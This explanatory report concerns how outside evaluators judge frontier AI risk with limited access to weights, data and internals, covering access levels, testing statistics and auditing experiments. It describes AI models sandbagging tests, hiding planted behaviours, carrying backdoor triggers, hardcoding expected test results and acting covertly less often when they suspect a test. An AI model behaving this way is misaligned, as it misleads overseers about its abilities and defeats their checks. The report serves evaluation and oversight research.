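# Judging AI risk when evaluators cannot see the weights, training data or internals

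## What do outside evaluators get to see, and why is the rest withheld?

External evaluation of AI is the assessment of a model, or of the company that made it, by people outside that company. It is most needed for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, because most of their developers keep them closed. Customers can send requests and read replies, but the developer keeps the model and the records of how it was built on its own servers. Governments, insurers and customers who want to know whether such a model is dangerous must take the developer's word or rely on outside evaluators, who depend on the developer for anything beyond what a customer sees.

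In 2025 the AI company Anthropic let two outside bodies test its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use and oversee them, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that the two bodies had less than a week. The model showed low rates of deception, but Apollo Research was unsure what to make of this, since a model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that more time and the developer's full test reports and transcripts can help evaluators work out whether this is happening. They add that in three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

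### Who the evaluators are and what they judge

Besides Apollo Research, the private evaluators include METR, a nonprofit that measures how much models can do without human help, and SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of dangerous biology. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free access to their models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, does work similar to UK AISI's.

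Outside evaluators are asked narrower questions than whether a model is safe. For GPT-5, released in 2025, OpenAI had outsiders assess whether the model could work alone on long tasks, scheme against its overseers, plan laboratory work or attack computer systems. In its guidance on evaluation reports, OpenAI sorts the claims that evaluators test into three groups: whether a model can do a certain thing, how well a safeguard holds up against attack, and how models compare under equal conditions. Testing any of these claims does not certify that a model is safe. UK AISI considers the science too young for evaluators to offer such certification, and describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

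### Kinds of access

The quality of an evaluation depends on what the evaluator can inspect. The usual terms for this access come from software testing, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the system and reads the outputs. This is enough to find out whether an unreleased model will explain how to grow a particular virus when asked in a particular way.

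Grey-box access also shows evaluators part of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word or some of its activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in all 1,000 trials. An evaluator who sees only the replies cannot tell whether the harmful answer is practically impossible or has a one in 10,000 chance, because at that rate 1,000 trials would produce no harmful answers about 90% of the time. An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can calculate the chance of a given harmful answer directly, but only for that exact wording.

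White-box access covers everything inside the model, including the weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds) and the gradients (which measure how a small change in the weights or the input would alter the output). The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model not to show it. If a little fine-tuning brings the ability back, and the examples did not themselves teach it, then safety training had not removed it. Casper and colleagues also describe a "de facto" white-box arrangement, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy the weights.

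Outside-the-box access means information about how the developer built and uses the system, including training data, code, documents and the results of internal tests. An evaluator with all the weights would still not know whether the developer had tested the same model and found more serious problems. In Casper and colleagues' table of techniques, even full white-box access does not let an evaluator assess the training data, so a complete audit would need both kinds of access.

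### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues describe how a developer can ration depth of access to the model, information about the model and time to work on it. They divide the information into training data, the set-up in which the model runs, internal test results and safety measures. A developer can disclose each of these in outline, in substance or in full.

The three affect one another. An evaluator who has only a week can make little use of a thick file of internal results. Output probabilities partly make up for a lack of time, because evaluators who have them need fewer samples to get a statistically firm result. But more of one kind of access cannot always make up for less of another. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, is very hard to find by querying the model, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set.

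From these ingredients Charnock and colleagues put together three access levels, each of which includes what the level before it offers.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, with the model's written reasoning visible; versions without safety training; filters switched off on request | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks words | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards any objective; full access to the filters |
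| Information | Outline of training topics; system prompt; the developer's assertions about its own tests; details of safeguards | Tool configurations; detailed description of internal test methods | Breakdown of training data; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Marked jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that hang on the result |

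The levels are meant to interpret the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as matching what the Code calls best practice, AL2 as matching the state of the art and AL3 as matching more innovative methods, but they concede that the Code allows other readings. They count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as white-box. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that it gave "grey-box access" unless the developer also lists what the evaluator could do.

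### What evaluators had received by early 2026

Evaluators usually got less access than even AL1 provides. The Code treats 20 business days as the norm for most evaluations, but the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same public access as ordinary users. Only a select few got earlier or greater access. Grey-box and white-box access remained very rare, and developers often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back to reassess them.

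Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator using white-box methods on a closed model, and no developer that had disclosed more about its training data than the outline in AL1. The most generous access they record went to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of the classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues relied on public documents, so they may have missed access that developers gave privately.

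Until recently, outsiders also often tested models late, using the final version shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). By then the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months, and some of the worst risks, such as a model tampering with the training of its successor, could arise in that period.

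Evaluators' access depended on developers' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off, confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see, and evaluators who depend on developers for access and sometimes for money. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessment as something firms may arrange at the times and depths they judge most informative. An interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) attributed the short testing windows and limited access to evaluators' need to stay on the companies' "good side". Some developers have since given deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)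 announced employee-like access for a METR team.

### The reasons for withholding

Security is the developers' first reason for withholding access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) observe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that it makes many developers hesitate to grant deep access. The worst case is theft of the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model and can remove its safeguards. Access can also leak smaller secrets. A language model computes its scores for tens of thousands of possible next words from a much shorter internal list of numbers. An outsider who collects enough scores can work out the length of that list, a design detail that developers keep secret. Charnock and colleagues cite this result as a risk of grey-box access, and they warn that activations and gradients could let an evaluator reconstruct still more. They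 and Casper and colleagues partly answer the worry by pointing out that evaluators can work through a controlled interface or on the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave. The risk of theft is therefore a strong argument against handing over a copy of the weights, but a much weaker one against white-box testing itself.

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because an evaluator cannot unlearn them. Methods of choosing and cleaning training data are valuable to competitors, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally pass know-how between them. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information is commercially sensitive, such as details about computing power and training, and some would help malicious actors. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential.

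The fear of misuse also applies to the findings. An evaluator who discovers how to get past a model's filters has in effect written instructions for doing so, and a transcript of a biology test may contain the information that the filters exist to block. Evaluators also often need a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and a dishonest evaluator could use it for a cyberattack. Accidents can also happen. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that model activity at two outside testing partners had gone beyond the intended boundaries of the test. Some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so the tests that reveal the most about a model's abilities are also among the riskier ones to run.

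Fear of legal exposure is plausibly another reason developers withhold access. A written finding that a model is dangerous can become evidence that the developer knew of the danger, and in an American lawsuit the other side can usually demand to see it. But an audit can also help a developer defend itself. Brundage and colleagues list evidentiary support in court among the benefits to developers, and a company that sought outside review and acted on it can show the court that it did so.

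The last reason is staff time. Somebody has to set up the accounts, supervise the visitors and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a release, when the people who know the model are busiest. A longer evaluation takes more staff time and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing a liaison and using standard terms so that each evaluation does not begin with a negotiation. Companies of this size seem able to spare the staff, though a small security team may be the bottleneck.

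### METR's two security incidents

The security argument depends on evaluators being easier to break into than developers, or at least on each evaluator adding another way in. METR (2026) published some evidence for this in August, in an account of two incidents from earlier in the year.

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher had largely left an AI model to write the control software, and a flaw in it silently disabled the login. An attacker found the page, asked an agent for its API key (the credential that lets a program use a developer's models) and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use so many credits that heavy use looked normal. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no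 access to anything sensitive.

The May incident came closer to what developers fear. Attackers who may have been after frontier models probed METR's public systems for weak points and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. During the same period, METR had accidentally left open a way to query one of its databases, and a bug exposed unpublished evaluation data through it. The database should have held nothing sensitive, but by mistake it included material from a category that covers the outputs of private models and hidden reasoning. An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they had found the bug or taken any data.

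Developers can fairly cite this record as a reason to limit evaluators' access. Criminals do target evaluators, and METR's internal barriers failed when somebody made the ordinary mistake of putting data in the wrong place. If the stolen key had given access to a model without safeguards, the thief might have had three weeks to use it. This account is METR's own, but an outside security firm confirmed METR's findings on the March theft. Several AI companies read the account in advance, and METR then made minor changes to the wording.

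But the incidents do not show that deep access endangers the weights. The most sensitive items in METR's list of the company data it handles are facts about designs, training, release dates and internal incidents; the list does not include weights. The incidents involved a credential and some transcripts, the kind of material that black-box testing produces, so refusing white-box access would not have prevented either one. Keeping sensitive transcripts on the developer's machines would have prevented the exposure in May, and a spending limit on the key would have cut short the theft in March.

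### The same reasons in the wrong hands

A developer could give every one of these reasons for withholding a damaging test result. Legitimate secrecy and concealment are hard to tell apart using METR's categories, which give internal incidents the same sensitivity rating as the model's design, even though an evaluator would badly want to know about the incidents. Charnock and colleagues list among the security risks of wider access that worrying behaviour might become public and hurt the company's reputation. That would harm the developer, but for everyone else such a disclosure is much of the point of an evaluation.

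Companies have also opposed access on grounds other than secrecy. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google may have believed it, but a company that wanted to keep inspectors away from its code would also have good reason to make it. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive is at work because the developer usually withholds the documents that would show it.

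## How much can be learned from queries alone?

Google argued in 2021 that testing inputs and outputs can do better than access to source code. A simple calculation can partly check this. Suppose an evaluator with black-box access sends a model m queries and gets no harmful reply. If the queries are independent and the model gives harmful replies at a true rate p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^m, which falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/m. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 3/m, though the result is compatible with every lower rate, including zero.

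Medical researchers know this as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and explains that regulators have drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a drug is harmless, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked. In AI testing, thoroughness depends largely on the grader, often another model, that marks the replies. If the grader misses half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles from 3/m to 6/m.

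If a model gives no harmful replies to 10,000 test queries, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. On a service handling 100 million queries a day, that rate would mean 30,000 harmful replies a day. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero, but the evaluator cannot know that from the test.

Evaluators can also work backwards to find how many queries a test needs. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction ε of queries, seeing it at least once with probability 1 − h takes about ln(1/h)/ε queries. Suppose a trigger, such as an odd phrase that switches off a model's refusals, appears once in 100,000 queries. A test of 10,000 queries would have about a 9.5% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the evaluator needs about 300,000 queries.

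| Queries, all clean | Highest failure rate still allowed (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million queries | Chance that the test met a 1-in-100,000 trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1 | Practically 100% |

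Safety engineers typically require systems that could cause severe harm to have a failure probability on the order of one in a billion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a critique of Google DeepMind's argument that its models lack the ability to scheme, points out that no known method reaches that standard through black-box testing alone, even for conventional systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a related theorem that, for any fixed testing budget, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is no longer informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. For harms that rare, it recommends that evaluators look for a different kind of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

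The numbers are less discouraging for dangers that an evaluator can name in advance. Suppose one query in 10,000 asks for help with a dangerous virus, which makes 10,000 such requests a day on the same service. If the evaluator spends all 10,000 test queries on requests of that kind and none gets a harmful reply, the bound of 3 in 10,000 applies to those requests alone and allows up to three harmful replies a day. Targeted testing doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought to ask about.

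### When test queries differ from real ones

The bound assumes that the queries are independent and that they resemble those the model will receive in use. Tests often don't fully meet the first assumption. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) gave four models the same set of about 90 prompts, first three times each and then up to 100 times each. For every model, fewer prompts were free of failures in the longer test. Broadwater cautions that repeated replies from one service may be correlated, which would make the usual error margins too narrow. Repetition also limits coverage, since an evaluator who sends 100 prompts 100 times each makes 10,000 queries but tries only 100 wordings.

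Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that paraphrasing a harmful request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had a model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries, but about once in five tries for the worst paraphrase.

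An OpenAI study of several releases in the GPT-5 series found that test queries predicted changes in misbehaviour better when they resembled real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Among kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

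Forecasts based on real conversations could still be wrong. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a search tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that did not work as they do in the product. They think out-of-date conversations contributed much less.

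Outside evaluators rarely have a developer's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For three recent OpenAI models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. But the errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure linked to agentic work, where a model uses tools and acts over many steps, than for the rest. The graders also did slightly worse without the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning before it answers. The average error rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and it rose much more for failures where the model hid uncertainty from the user. An outsider with black-box access could have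 produced such estimates, but only OpenAI could check their accuracy, because doing so required its private traffic.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a statistical certificate that needs no access to a model's internals but covers only a defined range of inputs. It guarantees nothing outside that range, so the operator needs a monitor to detect inputs that fall outside it. This approach suits a system with a narrow job, but not a general-purpose chatbot, which has no narrow range of inputs to certify.

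A mismatch can also arise when the tested system recognises the test and reacts to it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Adding different kinds of tests may then help less than an evaluator would hope. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that if a model behaves the same way whenever it detects a test, this limits what all the tests together can reveal.

### A proof of the limits

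Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how badly a mismatch between test queries and real use can mislead evaluators. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on certain trigger inputs, where it does harm. Triggers make up a fraction ε of the test queries and a larger fraction δ of the queries in real use. The harmful model need not be deceptive. One example is a self-driving car that its makers test on few snowy roads and sell to someone who drives in snow every day.

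A passive evaluator draws m queries at random from the test set. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no query contains a trigger, and the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart by their replies. In that case, any risk estimate the evaluator gives will be wrong for at least one of them.

The error depends on how far apart the two models' true risks are. Let L be the extra harm that a trigger causes, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the risks differ by at least δL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the average error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m. Suppose the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test queries (ε) but 10% of real ones (δ), and always causes the full harm (L = 1). The true risks are then zero and 10%. After 10,000 queries (m), no method of analysis can guarantee an average error below about 2.3 percentage points. More queries make little difference until their number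 approaches 1/ε, here 100,000.

Skilled testers choose each query based on the replies so far rather than at random, which makes them adaptive evaluators in Srivastava's terms. The proof handles this case by scattering the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that no reply helps the evaluator locate the triggers. Each query then hits a trigger with probability ε, however the evaluator chooses it, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. The minimum error becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε).

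In the same example, the bound is about two in a million, too small to cause much concern. It is this small because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, and δ drops out of the formula. So the adaptive theorem does not cover the case evaluators fear most, a trigger that is rare in tests but common in real use.

For that case, Srivastava uses a trapdoor one-way function from cryptography, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key (the trapdoor). Suppose every input has two parts, and the model misbehaves only if the function turns the second part into the first. A random pair almost never matches, but someone with the key can produce a matching second part for any first part, so in real use every input can be a trigger. An evaluator without the key cannot find a match in any feasible number of queries, and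 does practically no better than guessing at telling this model from a safe one.

This result depends on strong assumptions, including the existence of one-way functions, which cryptographers rely on but have never proved to exist. The evaluator must also be unable to compute the function in the easy direction. Otherwise they could pick any second part, compute the first and trigger the bad behaviour immediately. The construction is a deliberately planted backdoor, with an accomplice who supplies the key after release. It therefore matters much more to an evaluator who suspects sabotage than to one who worries about what ordinary training produces by accident.

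Srivastava's last theorem assumes the evaluator has white-box access and a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to tell whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus one, so a perfect probe scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0. To estimate the risk to within r, with probability h of a larger error, 18 ln(12/h)/(γ²r²) samples are enough. This number no longer depends on how rare the trigger is in testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

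But this comparison overstates the probe's value. The theorem assumes that the white-box evaluator has a sample of inputs from real use, which the black-box evaluators never receive. Anyone with that sample could run the model on it and count the harmful outputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that Srivastava's proof also uses, about 740 inputs would give the same precision without a probe. In this set-up, then, the white-box evaluator's advantage comes mainly from knowing what real use looks like. A probe would be worth more where the harm does not show in the output. The evaluator would still need to know the probe's error rates, though, and measuring them normally requires labelled examples of triggers that nobody has found yet. Probes also fail in practice.

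These theorems cover the worst case, and Srivastava acknowledges that they do not show that typical trained models contain hidden triggers. In practice, triggers also tend to have some structure, such as a date, a phrase or a type of user, and a tester with a good guess can do far better than chance. The theorems do show that an evaluator cannot rule out a hidden trigger through queries alone, and also needs either an assumption about how the model was made or evidence from another source.

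### Getting more from each query

A plain test records each reply only as harmful or harmless, not how likely the query was to produce harm. Yet a query that would produce a harmful reply once in 50 tries is far more worrying than one that would do so once in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability and use it to forecast failures. They take the ten highest probabilities in a test and rescale them using −log(−log p). On this scale, the highest values should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

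Researchers used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual result. Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

The method needs fewer queries with grey-box access, because output probabilities give the chance of a particular harmful sentence without repeated sampling. With black-box access, the evaluator has to send each query many times. Jones and colleagues did this with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, sending most of them 100 times each. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and their forecasts cover at most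 a thousand times as many queries as the test. So the method helps when a model receives many more queries in use than in testing, but not when it receives different kinds of queries.

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a single query. They alter the model's activations to make harmful replies more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful reply by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This gives an unbiased estimate for the original model with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling needs. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing such a reply.

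The same experiments show that asking once can miss most of the requests a model will answer harmfully. When Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests once each to Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When they sent each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

The method requires the weights, so an outside evaluator of a closed model would need white-box access or would need the developer to run it. The tests used small open-weight models and single exchanges. They mainly compared the method's estimates with runs of 10,000 ordinary samples, which are too few to confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000. Some of the estimates are as low as a few in a trillion, and there is little reason to trust those as exact numbers.

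With agents, the worry is often that one system will make many attempts at a long task. Evaluators may divide such a task into milestones, start the agent at each one in turn and see whether it reaches the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what evaluators can infer about a longer campaign when every test attempt fails. They reanalysed a published test from 2024 in which two Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. If an agent had the same chance of success at every milestone, and that chance was above about 8.8%, the probability of forty straight failures would be below 2.5%.

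How much assurance the forty failures provide depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it must pass all four milestones in a row. The failures then support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, the same failures support that claim for only 10 attempts.

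This analysis needs only black-box access, provided the evaluator can start the agent partway through the task. It gives a conditional guarantee rather than a forecast, so it has no hit rate. The main condition is that an agent that reaches a milestone by itself does no better from there than one the evaluator placed there. The test does not check this condition, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which milestone methods could underestimate how often agents completed the whole task.

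### What a single failure proves

An evaluator who finds a failure needs much less supporting evidence. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon even once, it can give them, however few queries the evaluator sent and however little else the developer disclosed. Someone still has to check that the instructions work and that the grader did not misread them. If the evaluator tested a version without safeguards, the failure shows what the model can do, but not whether the public could get it to do the same.

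Evaluators can't estimate a model's failure rate precisely from one failure. One harmful reply in 10,000 queries is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

With deeper access, evaluators can prove that a failure is possible when ordinary sampling finds none. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat a model's possible answers as a tree that branches at every word, with a probability on each branch. Their program uses the model's activations to pick branches that look likely to turn harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Unexplored branches can only increase the total, so the sum is a guaranteed minimum. In one test, they asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of a bomb. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer and could only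 put the rate below about 5%, while their search, with the same computing budget, proved a rate of at least 4 in 10 million. They used a crude keyword test for harm, but the same reasoning would apply with a better one.

No number of harmless replies can prove that a model is safe. Each one slightly lowers the upper bound on the failure rate, but only for queries like those in the test. The evaluator's limited view of the system is therefore a valid objection to a finding of safety, but not to a finding of danger. A developer can fairly dispute a finding of danger by showing that the evaluator misread the harmful reply or tested a different version of the model.

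## Do evaluators with deeper access reach better conclusions?

Researchers can test whether deeper access makes findings of safety more reliable by planting a hidden fault in a model, giving auditors a set of tools, and checking their verdicts against the known fault. In these experiments, deeper access has exposed faults that querying the model did not reveal, but it has also produced false alarms, and some of the best results came from better queries.

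### An auditing game for sandbagging

A model that sandbags performs below its real ability in tests, so its developer may release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could catch such models. A red team prepared five models for the final game. Two of them sandbagged on at least one test, which the red team could prove because a secret password raised their scores. The other three did not sandbag, though two of them behaved in odd but harmless ways.

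A "blue team" of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging and on which tests. In the first phase, it spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes on the models' activations, but it could not train the models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on a few worked examples. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each honest one.

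| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |
| Correct verdicts | | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

After the first phase, the blue team recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging on many of the tests. Neither score is better than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 correct verdicts on average. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the rules pushed the team to exaggerate its probabilities.

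Fine-tuning changed the team's verdict on Cedar. The team trained it repeatedly on a single transcript of another model solving a test question correctly, and Cedar's scores jumped on one test after another. The same method would have revealed Oak's sandbagging. When the researchers tried it after the game, one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points on the test where it sandbagged. During the game, the team ran out of time to try this. It had trained Oak on other tests and seen no improvement on the suspicious one, so it abandoned its only correct verdict from the first phase because of results from the new tool.

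Honest models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a science exam, which kept the team suspicious of it, but a reference model that the team knew to be honest gained the same amount on a reasoning test. A higher score after training therefore doesn't prove that a model was holding back, but it does show that the model can do more than the first test suggested, which is what an evaluator of dangerous capabilities most needs to know. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. An evaluator can train every model before measuring it, without deciding which ones were sandbagging. But that won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether a model deceives its overseers.

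In the first phase, the best evidence against Cedar came from probes the team had trained to tell honest statements from dishonest ones. Cedar's scores were high across many tests. But other models' harmless habits also triggered the probes, and Maple looked deceptive only because the team had compared it with too small a set of ordinary conversations. The team could not find a clean way to correct for the false alarms, so it gave the probes little weight and relied instead on transcripts and prompts, which misled it.

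The two phases are not a controlled comparison of access levels. The same people examined the same models in both phases, and they had already worked for 160 hours when the second began. They also had the weights from the start, so neither phase shows what a team with only black-box access would have concluded. An easier trial game was closer to a black-box test. In 40 person-hours, using only transcripts and prompts, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and did not wrongly flag any honest ones. Error rates can't be calculated from these games because there was only one blue team. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model that starts sandbagging on its own may resist fine-tuning better than their models did.

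### Comparing tools on the same models

AI agents can repeat an auditing game, which human auditors cannot do once they know the answers. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tools, more than 11,000 audits in all.

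With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them needed the weights. Each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, which had the audited model continue a reply the auditor had begun, write the user's next message, or complete raw text. A normal chat window doesn't allow this, so a developer could help evaluators considerably by offering a more flexible interface, without exposing the model's internals.

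White-box tools did less well, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by more than three points. With one tool, which altered models' activations to steer them towards honesty, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the models often admitted to faults they did not have. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

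Sometimes the agent had the right evidence but did not recognize what it meant. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A white-box tool picked up features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. A human expert, or a stronger agent, might get more from the same tools. The planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, since brief fine-tuning leaves fairly clear traces in a model's activations.

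In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) got much better results from queries, but on far simpler systems. They planted flaws in 24 models that predict how stroke patients will fare from 25 facts about each patient. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could only ask for predictions, found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. Liu and Yang also tested whether the weights helped Astra describe two networks without planted flaws, but not whether they helped it find flaws. Its descriptions explained 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions with the weights, compared with 94.7% without them. An auditor can vary each of 25 inputs in turn, whereas a language model accepts any text. Queries also led to false alarms in this study. Of Astra's reports of problems that could be checked against the model, 60% failed, though most of these described real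 but small irregularities.

Access to a model's internals can also show an auditor which test to try. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that looks for bias by altering a model's activations. It often found substantial bias where a standard black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, so an auditor could have found it without internal access, but only by choosing the right test.

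### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is the strongest reason to want access to its internals. The evaluator needs to know whether the model recognised the test, and what it would have done if it had not.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, gives one measurement of how deeper access affects evaluators' conclusions. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's model o3. When they removed the passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary customers don't have, but not access to its activations or weights.

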